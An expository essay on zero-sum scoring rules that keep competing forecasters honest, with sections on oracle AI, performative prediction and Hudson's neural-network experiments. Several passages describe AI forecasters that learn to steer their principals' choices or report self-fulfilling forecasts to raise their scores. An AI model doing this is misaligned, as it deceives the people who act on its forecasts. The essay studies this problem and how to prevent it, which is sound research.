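The proof uses the principal's preferences only to compare one forecast with another. The principal's ranking must be *complete*, meaning that it can compare any two distributions, and *transitive*, meaning that if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C. Hudson also assumes a fixed way of breaking ties. The ranking doesn't have to come from a utility function, so the zero-sum score also suits principals for whom no payment reliably gets one adviser to recommend the right action, such as Machina's mother and the principal who first minimises the chance of the bad outcome.

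Even a principal who maximises expected utility gains from using the zero-sum score instead of paying one adviser by results. The score strictly rewards honesty about the whole distribution of outcomes for the action taken, not only about its expected utility.

### What the theorem assumes

Hudson uses "true distribution" to mean a distribution that all the advisers know. Shared beliefs would be enough, and the principal would then take the action that is best according to those beliefs. If one adviser knows nothing and calls all outcomes equally likely, that adviser's score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it from the others' scores doesn't change their incentive to steer.

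The theorem also assumes that the advisers have reached an equilibrium. An honest adviser never expects to score below zero, whatever the others do, but honesty doesn't always give the highest expected score when a rival has made a mistake. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.4, and the rival reports 0.45 for A and 0 for B. If the adviser reports honestly, the principal takes A and the adviser expects to score only 0.005. If the adviser reports 0.51 for B instead, the principal takes B and the adviser expects to score about 0.30, because the rival's forecast for B is so far off. The rival could expect a better score by changing that forecast, so these reports are not an equilibrium, but a principal with such advisers would get bad advice.

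The advisers must also act separately. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that Kilgour and Gerchak's score rewards some members of a group for coordinating their forecasts if their beliefs differ. Suppose one of three advisers believes that an event has probability 0.2 and another believes it has probability 0.8. If both report 0.5 instead, their combined zero-sum score under the quadratic rule rises by 0.18 whether or not the event happens, at the third adviser's expense. The principal does not learn that they disagreed. An intermediary, such as a website that collects forecasts, could earn this profit without knowing anything about the event.

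Such a coalition gains nothing in Hudson's model, where all the advisers have the same beliefs. If every adviser outside the coalition is honest, any lie about the action taken lowers the coalition's total score. If every adviser joins, the total is zero whatever they report.

### Staying optimistic when advisers disagree

A principal who ignores every forecast but the most favourable one loses nothing in equilibrium, because the advisers agree in their forecasts for the action the principal takes. But the advisers have to believe that the principal would also do this if they disagreed. That would seem reckless, since an adviser who says that a project will probably fail may be right, and Hudson acknowledges that a principal with two conflicting forecasts may not be willing to throw half of the information away.

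Honesty is an equilibrium under any decision rule, because an adviser with honest rivals can't score above zero. Optimism rules out other equilibria. Suppose the principal instead believed the gloomier forecast. One adviser could then claim that A cannot succeed, and the principal would take B. A rival could at best force a tie by making B look just as bad. If the principal breaks ties in favour of B, no rival can get the principal to take A, so nothing tests the lie about it. Under the optimistic rule, one honest adviser is enough to overcome such a lie.

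#### Averaging the forecasts

Many principals would find it more natural to average the two forecasts for each action and take the action with the best average. Hudson proves that this works with two advisers if the principal's preferences satisfy the *independence axiom*. The axiom requires that a principal who prefers distribution $x$ to $y$ also prefers a mixture of $x$ and $z$ to a mixture of $y$ and $z$ in the same proportions. Maximising expected utility satisfies it, and so does minimising the probability of the bad outcome first. The investor who subtracts the variance from the mean and the mother in Machina's example both violate it.

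Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.4, but the first adviser reports 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. If the second adviser is honest, the averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, and the principal chooses B. The second adviser can do better by reporting 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, repeating the first adviser's false forecast for A as its own forecast for B. The averages are then 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B, so the principal chooses A and the second adviser gains 0.32. Each average is now an equal mixture of the true probability for that action and the same false forecast, so by the axiom the principal chooses the better action.

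With three advisers, averaging can fail because one honest adviser may be unable to outweigh the other two. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, and all three advisers report 0 for A and 0.6 for B. One adviser can raise A's average to at most 1/3 and lower B's only to 0.4, so the principal still takes B. No adviser can gain by changing their forecasts alone, which makes the reports an equilibrium. Under the optimistic rule, any one of the three could expect to gain 1.28 by reporting 0.8 for A.

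Two advisers acting together could also break this equilibrium. If both reported 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, the principal would take A, and each would expect 0.64 at the third adviser's expense. Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of advisers if no group of them can gain by changing their reports together. Collusion therefore helps here, although it threatened honest forecasts in Chun and Shachter's setting.

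Hudson's 2024 preprint describes another fix for larger groups: the principal usually averages all the forecasts but occasionally leaves out one adviser at random. According to the preprint, this works for any number of advisers, but it fails in the example above if the principal rarely leaves anyone out. Suppose the principal does so 5% of the time. To get A taken when one of the other two is left out, an adviser must report less than 0.4 for B. That report lowers the adviser's score by at least 0.08 whenever the principal still takes B, and raises it by at most 1.28, at most one time in 30. The adviser therefore does better to go along with the lie. The conference version of the paper omits this fix. Two advisers are enough for all of Hudson's other results, so a principal who wants to average has little reason to consult more.

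#### Believing one adviser at random

The principal can also pick one adviser at random and take the action that looks best under that adviser's forecasts. Hudson proves that this works with two or more advisers and requires neither optimism nor the independence axiom.

The principal will sometimes believe an adviser who is honest about every action. The principal then takes the best action, and any rival who misjudged it loses points. When the principal believes a rival instead, the honest adviser still expects a score of at least zero. Since equilibrium scores are zero, no adviser in equilibrium makes errors that an honest rival could gain from. Each adviser must therefore be honest about the best action and about the action their own forecasts favour. These must be the same action, because otherwise the adviser would be ranking a worse action above a better one while being honest about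 both. So in equilibrium the principal takes the best action, whichever adviser the draw selects.

The principal still has to commit to ignoring everyone else if the advisers disagree. For a principal with ordinary preferences and two advisers, averaging seems the most credible of these rules because it is close to what the principal would want to do anyway.

### Forecasts for the actions not taken

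In the original example, an adviser could report 0.1 for B instead of 0.25 without lowering its score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that might still be taken once the forecast is known, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the others. Hudson's main theorem guarantees only observationally correct forecasts. An adviser never gains by lying about the other actions, but small lies about them don't lower its score.

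Larger lies are risky. In equilibrium, no adviser can claim that another action is better than the best one really is, because the optimistic principal would then take it. An adviser who makes an action look much too bad can also lose to a rival who gets that action taken with a more accurate forecast. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4, and one of two advisers reports 0.2 for B. The other can report just over 0.5 for B, so that the principal takes B. The second adviser's forecast is off by about 0.1 and the first's by 0.2, so the second adviser expects to gain about 0.06.

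With two advisers, two outcomes and the quadratic rule, an adviser's error about an untaken action can be at most the gap between that action's probability of the better outcome and the best action's. If the best action's probability is 0.5 and action B's is 0.4, the forecast for B must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. If B's is 0.25, the forecast can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The principal can rely on the forecasts for actions that are nearly as good as the best one, but learns little about the poor ones.

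Hudson notes that the limit depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, an adviser who gives zero probability to something that could happen has an expected score of minus infinity if the principal takes the action. A rival would gain by persuading the principal to take it, which rules out that lie. With more than two outcomes, the limit also depends on how easily a small change in a forecast can change the principal's choice. If one outcome is enormously valuable, a rival can make an action look best by giving that outcome slightly more probability, with almost no loss of accuracy.

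#### Seeking out disagreement

A different decision rule makes the advisers honest about every action. The principal takes an action on which their forecasts differ or, if they agree about every action, the one that looks best. Hudson proves that this rule is strictly proper with the zero-sum score, which means full honesty is the only equilibrium.

If all the advisers tell the same lie about an action, one of them can switch to the truth. They then disagree only about that action, so the principal takes it and the honest adviser gains. In equilibrium, the advisers agree about every action and the principal takes the best one.

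Hudson warns that this depends heavily on all the advisers knowing the exact truth. Suppose two advisers agree that A has a 0.5 chance of success and B a 0.25 chance, but because of rounding, one reports 0.010 for C and the other 0.011. The principal then has to take C, which both advisers consider almost hopeless. Under the optimistic rule or averaging, errors this small would normally still lead to a near-best action. The promise to act on disagreement is also hard to believe when the action would be a disaster.

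#### Randomising only over acceptable actions

Chen and colleagues show how to make a forecaster honest about every action, but the principal must give even the worst action some chance of being chosen. Hudson shows that competition between advisers allows a compromise, in which the principal randomises only over actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth.

Suppose actions A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. The principal applies the optimistic rule and considers only actions whose chance of success appears to be at least 0.2. It takes the best of these with probability 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the others. If the forecasts are honest, the principal takes A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.1, and never C.

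If both advisers report 0.1 for B, the principal drops B from the list. Either adviser can put it back by reporting 0.25, and will gain when the principal takes B. If both report 0.3 for C, the principal adds C to the list, and either adviser can gain by reporting truthfully instead. Neither has a reason to correct a report of 0.1 for C, but that report doesn't affect the decision.

Hudson's theorem covers any optimistic way of randomising that meets three conditions:

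- Making an action look better never reduces its probability to zero.
- Making an action look worse never reduces another action's probability to zero.
- Changing the forecast for an action that has zero probability before and after the change doesn't affect the probabilities of the others.

In every equilibrium, the principal then chooses each action with the same probability as if they knew the truth, and the advisers are honest about every action the principal might take.

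This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' proof that strict honesty about every action requires full support, since the advisers can still lie about C. It works for B because a rival can put a wrongly excluded action back on the list, which a single adviser has no reason to do.

The principal also doesn't have to divide the scores by the probability of the action, or even know that probability exactly, because the rival's score removes the incentive to steer. But without the division, advisers have only a weak incentive to be honest about unlikely actions. An adviser who reports 0.35 for B loses 0.02 if the principal takes B, but only 0.002 on average, because B is unlikely. The principal could multiply all the scores by a large number at no cost, since they add up to zero, but the advisers would then face larger risks.

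### Whether only zero-sum scores work

Hudson also proves a converse, that among symmetric scoring rules only the zero-sum score can achieve these results. Symmetry means that the payments and the decision rule don't depend on how the actions, outcomes or advisers are labelled, except that the principal may use the labels to break ties. In the conference version, the rule must work for any complete and transitive preferences, and the score may include an extra amount that depends only on the rivals' reports, such as a fixed fee. The total paid to the advisers therefore needn't be zero, and "zero-sum" describes how each adviser's score responds to their own forecast.

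The 2024 preprint states the theorem more broadly, for any symmetric rule that leads to the right action and an honest forecast for it in equilibrium. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* explains that this version is too broad, because one can change a zero-sum score so that it behaves oddly outside equilibrium. For example, suppose the principal doubles the zero-sum scores of two advisers whenever their forecasts for the chosen action differ by more than 0.35. An honest adviser's expected score is still never below zero, so the proof of the main theorem still works. But if A succeeds with probability 0.5 and the rival reports 0.2, an adviser's expected score is 0.18 for reporting 0.5 and about 0.35 for reporting 0.56, which triggers the doubling. Hudson's post therefore adds the condition that, once the principal has taken an action, honesty about it must be strictly best whatever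 the rivals reported. The conference version builds this condition into its definitions.

Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that designers will have to build in the zero-sum score explicitly. This follows for designs that meet all the theorem's conditions, but other designs remain possible. Paying one adviser a share of the principal's result is not symmetric, because it treats good outcomes differently from bad ones. Chen and colleagues require the principal to choose at random, and their payment depends partly on the probability the principal gave the chosen action. The theorem covers only designs that treat advisers alike, so it doesn't rule out giving them different jobs, such as having one recommend an action and another forecast its outcome.

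## Many possible actions, and training AI models on the zero-sum score

Hudson proposes the zero-sum score mainly for AI models. *Oracle AI* is the idea of using very capable models safely by having them only make predictions and not pursue goals of their own. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, so results about scoring rules apply directly to them. The worry is that a model rewarded for accuracy can also gain by making the world easier to predict.

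### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a forecast of a single event is performative, meaning that the event's probability depends on the report. Let $f(r)$ be that probability after the forecaster reports $r$. A report $r$ is honest if it is still correct after the forecaster makes it, that is, if $f(r)=r$. Such a report is a *fixed point* of $f$.

Sometimes no possible forecast is honest. Suppose the intensive care unit in Hudson's medical example gets a single forecast of each patient's chance of dying and gives extra care if the forecast is above 70%. A patient's true chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because the patient then gets the extra care, and any other forecast is too low because the patient doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast is exactly 70%, which has an expected score of 0.74 but denies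 the patient extra care. A forecast of 71% would get the patient that care but has an expected score of only 0.16.

Even if there is exactly one honest report, it need not be the best one, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove for every strictly proper rule. One of their examples is a newspaper that publishes an AI model's forecast of a bank run, which depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, the probability of a run after a report of $r$ is $0.36+0.4r$, so the only honest report is 0.6. The quadratic rule gives these expected scores:

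| Reported probability of a run | Actual probability after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.532 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.536 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.532 |

The report with the highest expected score, 0.8, is wrong and also makes a run more likely. A slight exaggeration loses little score for inaccuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, but it moves the event's probability away from 0.5, where the honest expected score is lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is typical. If a smooth $f$ is drawn at random, then under mild conditions the probability that a report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal is zero.

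With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the error in an optimal report is at most the slope of $f$ times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, this bound is $0.4\times0.3=0.12$, which equals the error in the report of 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly drawn linear effects. In the 948 runs that finished, the average Euclidean distance between the reported and actual distributions was 0.10.

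A different scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes if there are two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of $f$. But the stakes then vary exponentially, so a mistake near 2/3 might cost a human forecaster millions of dollars, while the same mistake near 1/2 might cost a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Even honest reports would not be enough to protect the bank. In the original example, $f$ is curved and has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.82, even though the bank is probably safe at one and probably fails at the other.

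### Searching a large set of actions

Conditional forecasts remove this problem if a forecast affects the outcome only through the action someone takes in response. The two death rates in the intensive care example are the same whatever the forecaster says, so there is always a correct pair of forecasts. Boeken and colleagues also prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, there are possible mechanisms for which no correct forecast exists. The forecaster still has an incentive to steer the principal's choice, which the zero-sum score is meant to remove.

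The condition fails if the principal describes the actions too coarsely. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Describing the actions in more detail fixes this, but the number of actions can then become enormous.

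Hudson shows that the principal doesn't have to compare them all. The principal splits the actions into two halves and asks the advisers what would happen if the search continued within each half. The principal keeps the half with the better forecast, splits it again, and stops when one action is left. Suppose there are eight actions with these chances of success:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
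|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

In the first round, the honest forecast for A–D is 0.55, because a search there would end at B, and the honest forecast for E–H is 0.70. The principal keeps E–H, even though those actions are worse on average. It then compares E–F, at 0.15, with G–H, at 0.70, and finally G with H. It takes G after three comparisons, and would need twenty to choose from a million actions.

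When the outcome is known, the principal applies the zero-sum score to the forecasts for E–H, for G–H and for G. The argument that the advisers stay honest works backwards from the last round, which is an ordinary choice between two actions. By the main theorem, the principal chooses G in that round, so in the round before, the pair G–H is equivalent to the single action G. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An adviser also expects zero from the later rounds whichever half the principal keeps, and so can't gain by steering the search. Hudson therefore leaves out the extra payment based on rivals' reports that the basic mechanism allows.

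The search reduces the principal's work, but not necessarily the advisers'. To forecast the result for A–D, the advisers have to know that the principal would end up choosing B. With more than two outcomes, they therefore have to predict the principal's preferences, which they don't need to know to forecast the result of a single action.

The principal can usually shorten the search to one comparison by first asking a forecaster which action the search will end with. The principal scores this answer by an ordinary strictly proper rule, not a zero-sum one. If the forecaster names G, the principal compares G with the group of all the other actions, whose best member is B, and takes G. If the forecaster names B, the group of other actions looks better, at 0.70, and the search continues there. The search ends with G whatever the forecaster says, so the forecaster does best by naming G.

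The forecaster who names the action should not also be one of the competing advisers. If one were, an adviser who had named B with certainty could claim that B succeeds with probability 0.71. The adviser would lose about 0.05 in the contest, but the principal would take B, and the adviser's quadratic score for naming B would rise from −1 to 1.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the zero-sum score on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. Another neural network, with random weights, determined the true probability of each outcome given the context and the action. The principal had a randomly generated utility function and chose each action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its expected utility according to the forecasts (*softmax*). Where forecasts disagreed, the principal used the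 optimistic rule.

Softmax makes the principal's choice respond smoothly to the forecasts. Under the max rule, a small change in a forecast usually has no effect on the chosen action and occasionally switches it, so gradient-based training gets no useful gradient. But softmax gives every action some probability of being chosen, so the experiments did not directly test the deterministic choice in the main theorem.

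The models learned from a logarithmic score, and Hudson had the training take into account how each forecast affected the principal's choice. Let $d_a$ be the probability of action $a$ and $S_a$ the model's expected accuracy score if the principal takes it. The model's overall expected score is $\sum_a d_aS_a$, and a small change in its forecasts changes this by

$$\sum_a d_a\,\Delta S_a+\sum_a S_a\,\Delta d_a.$$

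The first sum rewards accuracy. The second rewards the model for making high-scoring actions more likely, which is the incentive to steer.

With a rival whose score is $R_a$, the second sum becomes $\sum_a(S_a-R_a)\,\Delta d_a$. The first sum doesn't change, because training treats the rival's forecasts as fixed.

Hudson implemented the rival in two ways. In the *exact* version, the rival was a copy of the model with identical forecasts, so $S_a=R_a$ and the second sum was zero. The other version used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model, and trained each against the other. Hudson also applied dropout to the exact version and to the comparison model, which had no rival, so that only the scoring differed.

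| Training | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy on all actions | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | Rose the most | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early, at a lower level |
| Exact copy | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |
| Two dropout versions | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

The two zero-sum versions performed similarly, and each differed significantly from the model without a rival in both accuracy and utility. The model without a rival would have looked like the best of the three to someone who checked only the forecasts that were tested. Its steering also reinforced itself, because the worse its forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the principal away from that action. Training therefore discouraged corrections that would have made the principal more likely to take it.

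The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a third treatment, similar to training on historical data, that removed the effect on the principal's choice from the training calculation. The third treatment worked about as well as the exact version, as the formula predicts, because both leave only the first sum.

The dropout version reduced steering faster and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the third treatment but not over the exact version. Hudson's 2024 preprint speculates that dropout led the principal to try a wider range of actions. The conference paper suggests that when two forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains if the principal takes the action, which helps training resume progress after it stalls. The formula fits the second explanation, since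 $S_a-R_a$ is then positive for the more accurate forecast, but neither version of the paper reports a test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

Hudson repeated the experiments with averaged forecasts, with the quadratic score, with more than two forecasts in the contest, with models first trained on historical data, and with a principal who considered only actions of above-median expected utility. None of these changes made a major difference. The last result is the most reassuring, because that principal had zero probability of choosing some actions.

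The experiments are evidence that gradient-based training can find the honest solution that the theorem describes. They provide little evidence about whether a model would learn to steer in the first place, because Hudson built the incentive to steer into the training. The success of the exact version nearly follows from algebra, since that incentive cancels exactly. The dropout result is more informative because the incentive did not cancel exactly, but the two forecasts still came from one network and so from nearly the same information.

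### Training outside the toy environment

Developers don't normally tell a model in training how its forecasts will change events. They adjust its forecast towards the outcome and treat the outcome as fixed. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) calls this a stop-gradient and shows that under suitable conditions it leads to honest reports. In the simplified bank example, suppose developers repeatedly refit the model to the actual probability of a run given its last forecast. A forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.72, then 0.648, then 0.619, and settles at 0.6 instead of the higher-scoring 0.8.

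This removes the incentive to make events predictable, but it doesn't make training favour the honest reports that benefit people. In the version with three fixed points, a forecast that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.1 and one that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.9. Whether the bank survives may therefore depend on how the developers initialised the model.

Other kinds of training can restore the incentive to steer. Treutlein and Hudson cite policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries out reports and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. If steering raises the score, the method reinforces it. The same happens if developers try many training set-ups and keep the one with the best total score. Hudson adds that a model trained only on past data might learn to search for the report with the highest expected score. Once people act on its forecasts, that search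 would take their reactions into account.

This is hard to rule out during *pretraining*, when a language model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text. Nobody chose an action because of the model's forecasts of that text, so every $\Delta d_a$ is zero. The ordinary score and the zero-sum score therefore train the model in the same direction, and pretraining on either does not favor a model that will later be honest over one that will steer.

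People discussing the method online have suggested removing any steering afterwards, as in the second experiment, or mixing simulated decisions into the pretraining data. Human decisions would probably cost too much at that scale, but simple AI decision makers could replace people, and older models could write the scenarios. The model might learn not to steer in situations that resemble the simulated ones but still steer in others.

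The problem would matter most if developers used forecasts to train other AI systems. Hudson imagines a system that proposes several actions, only one of which can be carried out in the real world. Developers would have to judge the rest by their forecast outcomes, and if the forecaster steers, the system would learn to propose predictable actions instead of good ones. Training this way also requires honest forecasts for actions not taken, so the principal would have to choose at random among the acceptable actions.

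Hudson called for tests in more complex environments, especially with real data. No such test, or replication of the original experiments, seems to have appeared by late 2026. Boeken and colleagues cite the contest as one solution and propose another that needs only one forecaster but several outcomes for each action. Suppose a hospital gives $n$ similar patients the same treatment, a share $\hat p$ of them recover, and the forecast was $r$. The forecaster's penalty is

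$$(\hat p-r)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The second term estimates how much of the error is due to chance. With two patients and a true recovery rate of 0.5, an honest forecaster gains 0.25 if exactly one recovers and loses 0.25 otherwise, for an average of zero. The average is zero for every recovery rate, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer predictable treatments.

But the forecaster has no reason to prefer good treatments either. A forecaster who falsely called the best treatment useless but was honest about the second best would also expect a penalty of zero. In Hudson's contest, a rival who knew the truth could gain by exposing that lie.

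## Advisers who know different things

The advisers in Hudson's contest all know the same things, so each can recognise and exploit the others' lies, and this keeps them honest. But a principal often consults several people because they know different things. An adviser who knows more than a rival can also profit from the rival's honest mistakes, and the size of that profit depends on which action the principal takes.

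### Profiting from a rival's mistake

Suppose a company must choose between projects X and Y. Two advisers agree that Y has a 0.4 chance of success. Without a test result, both would give X a 0.5 chance, but one of them, the informed adviser, has seen a test showing that X will certainly fail. The company pays them by the zero-sum score with the quadratic rule.

If the company takes an action with success probability $q$, an adviser who forecast it honestly expects to score $2(r'-q)^2$, where $r'$ is the rival's forecast. The informed adviser expects to score 0 if the company takes Y, because the rival is right about Y, and $2(0.5)^2=0.5$ if it takes X. The better-informed adviser always gains most from the action on which the rival is most wrong, whether that action is good or bad.

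Under the optimistic rule, the informed adviser doesn't even have to lie. The company believes the rival's forecast of 0.5 for X and takes the project, even though the informed adviser has just said it will fail.

Averaging would lead to the right choice if both advisers were honest, but the informed adviser has a reason not to be. The table assumes that the rival reports its own beliefs, 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y:

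| Informed adviser's report for X | Report for Y | Average for X | Average for Y | Company takes | Informed adviser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Y | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.4 | X | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.245 | X | 0.5 |

By raising its forecast for X to 0.31, the informed adviser loses some accuracy but still gains about 0.31. It loses nothing by lowering its forecast for Y, because nobody will test that forecast. Believing one adviser at random doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either, because an honest informed adviser then expects 0.25, while one who ranks Y just below X expects almost 0.5.

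However, a rival who knows that the other adviser has seen a test may not report its own beliefs. Suppose the rival expects an honest report of the test and thinks good and bad results are equally likely, where a good result means that X is certain to succeed. Under averaging, the company will then take X only after a good result. The rival's forecast for X is therefore scored only if X is going to succeed, so reporting 0.79 instead of 0.5 reduces the rival's average loss from 0.25 to about 0.04. But if the rival reports 0.79, the informed adviser can gain about 1.25 after a bad result by reporting just 0.02 for X, which is enough to get X taken. This example doesn't include a full equilibrium analysis, which would have to follow these reactions until neither adviser could gain by changing its report.

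Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would keep advisers honest when they have private information, and came to doubt that one exists. The main obstacle, which the rival also faces here, is that advisers gain by forecasting what will happen given that the principal chose an action, and that choice depends on what the other advisers know.

### Making the advisers more alike

Hudson gives the example of two AI models that predict how a user would rate different films. They are about equally good, except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other model gains whenever the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, so it has an incentive to steer the user towards the film. The flawed model loses when the user watches it, but may be unable to prevent this, and has no reason to try if it believes its own forecast.

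Developers could try to avoid such gaps by training the models together, so that competition corrects each model's errors. Hudson also hopes that similarly capable models would struggle to guess where a rival is wrong, so trying to exploit the rival would rarely be worth the risk. Hudson regards this as a stopgap that probably wouldn't work for very powerful models.

Another option is to use two copies of one model, which have the same knowledge. This works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that reasons "whatever I report, the other will report too" expects a score of zero from every forecast, so the contest gives it no reason to be honest. Hudson considers preventing this reasoning an open problem.

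A reader of Hudson's work proposed giving the two copies slightly different inputs. In the film example, the developers could randomly change ten of the user's thousand past ratings for one copy and a different random ten for the other. The copies would then disagree a little, but neither could predict when it would have the advantage. Hudson replied that a small change in the input might change the forecast a lot, and that a model that predicted this might distort its forecasts.

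The reader also suggested disturbing the networks' internal activations, which is roughly what dropout did in Hudson's experiments. Hudson counts the success of that version as evidence about advisers with different information. The evidence is weak for cases like the company's, where the informed adviser knows exactly where the rival is wrong, because random noise gave neither forecast a lasting advantage.

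None of these methods lets the principal learn what only one adviser knows. Hudson conjectures that some scoring rule and decision rule would do so if the advisers started from the same prior beliefs and made repeated public forecasts. The idea resembles Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people with the same prior cannot disagree if they know each other's opinions. If the forecasts converged on what the advisers know collectively, the advisers would have the same beliefs and the main theorem would apply. Hudson hasn't proved the conjecture. The difficulty is that an adviser might mislead the others in an early round to profit from their errors later, like a trader in a decision market who expects to trade again.

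### One adviser recommends, another forecasts

Caspar Oesterheld suggested dividing the work between two advisers instead. The recommender names an action, and the company takes it and pays the recommender in proportion to the utility of the result. The forecaster hears the recommendation and predicts the action's outcome, and the company pays the forecaster for accuracy using an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule.

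The recommender wants the action with the highest expected utility, and the forecaster's report cannot change the recommender's pay. The forecaster is in the same position as the weatherman, because the action is already settled. Neither has to know what the other believes, so both remain honest however much their beliefs differ. The company also gets an honest forecast of the whole distribution of outcomes. If the company maximises expected utility over three or more outcomes, no payment could reliably get both this forecast and a good recommendation from one adviser.

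The drawback is that only the recommender's knowledge affects the choice. Suppose again that a good test result was as likely as a bad one. If the informed adviser makes the recommendation, the company takes X after a good result and Y after a bad one, so its chance of success is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$. If the advisers swap jobs, the recommender always recommends X and the company succeeds half the time. To assign the jobs well, the company has to know which adviser is likely to be better informed.

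After a bad test result, an informed forecaster will say that X is going to fail, and the company has to take X anyway. That commitment is hard to keep, and if the company might back out, the forecast affects the decision again. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects to score 1 if the company takes X but only 0.52 if it takes Y, so the forecaster has a reason to hide the test result.

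The same problem arises if the forecaster speaks first. The company could show the recommender the forecaster's predictions for both projects, but Oesterheld points out that the forecaster would then want to mislead the recommender. Suppose the recommender believes whatever the forecaster says. If the forecaster is honest, the recommender names Y and the forecaster scores 0.52. If the forecaster instead reports 0.01 for X and 0 for Y, the recommender names X and the forecaster scores almost 1. A recommender who understands this will distrust the forecasts, and the company again loses the benefit of the forecaster's knowledge.

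Pooling what the advisers know is easier in the final forecast. The recommender can reveal the recommended action's expected utility by buying shares at rising prices, and the forecaster can see this estimate before making a forecast. The company can pay the forecaster for improving on the estimate, as in a market scoring rule. A forecaster who lowers X's probability of success from 0.5 to 0 then earns 0.5. This payment is safe because the forecaster can't influence the choice of action, but that also means the better forecast comes too late to improve the choice.

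### Auctioning the right to decide

If the company doesn't know which adviser should make the recommendation, it can hold a *decision auction*, in which it sells the right to decide to the highest bidder. The winner pays their own bid or, in another version, the second-highest bid, and later receives a payment proportional to the utility of the result.

Suppose a success pays 1, a failure pays 0, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. After a good test result, the informed adviser bids 1, wins at a price of 0.5 and takes X. After a bad result, the informed adviser bids only 0.4, the value of Y, so the rival wins with a bid of 0.5, pays 0.4 and takes X, which fails. The informed adviser's good news affects the decision, but the bad news may not, because an adviser who expects a project to fail can only decline to bid for it.

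A rival who knows about the test can do better by inferring from the price of 0.4 that the result was bad and taking Y instead. The auction in this example can therefore lead to the right choice after either result, as long as the winner draws the right conclusion from the price. The winner can't use the price this way in a variant where the advisers submit sealed bids for a share in each project. The company takes the project with the higher winning bid and refunds the winner of the other auction, so a bid of 0.5 for X commits the company to X.

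Auctions favour optimists, as Hudson's optimistic rule does. This is an advantage over conditional markets, where traders can claim that an action would be a disaster and so prevent anyone from finding out. In an auction, an adviser who disagrees can buy the right to try it. But an adviser who pays 0.9 for the right to decide when the best project has a 0.5 chance of success loses 0.4 on average, so reckless bidders lose their money over many decisions.

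*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that makes a long series of decisions with limited computing power. Hypotheses take the place of bidders, and each recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent estimates only if it keeps testing that hypothesis and the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

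For example, suppose that in each round the agent can either take a certain 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. If the agent can't predict the digits, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the bet will fall short by 0.4 per test on average, so the agent may reject it. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 from the certain payment is always right, so the agent must eventually estimate its reward at 0.6 or more and earn at least 0.6 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove such results only in the limit of infinitely many decisions. A principal who faces one large decision can't rely on bidders that overpromise having already lost their money.

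Hanson was asked why a principal shouldn't just auction its decisions. He answered that markets let thousands of traders contribute, that few people could afford to buy a whole decision, and that many would fear what the buyers might do with such power. The principal can make the auction cheaper by selling only a small share of the result, but one bidder would still get the right to decide and would have less at stake.

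### Giving every adviser a share

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a principal can achieve with several advisers if everyone starts from a *common prior*, meaning that the advisers and the principal would all have the same beliefs given the same evidence. Each adviser then sees some private evidence, such as the test of project X. A mechanism is truthful if it has an equilibrium in which the principal always takes the action that is best given all the advisers' evidence.

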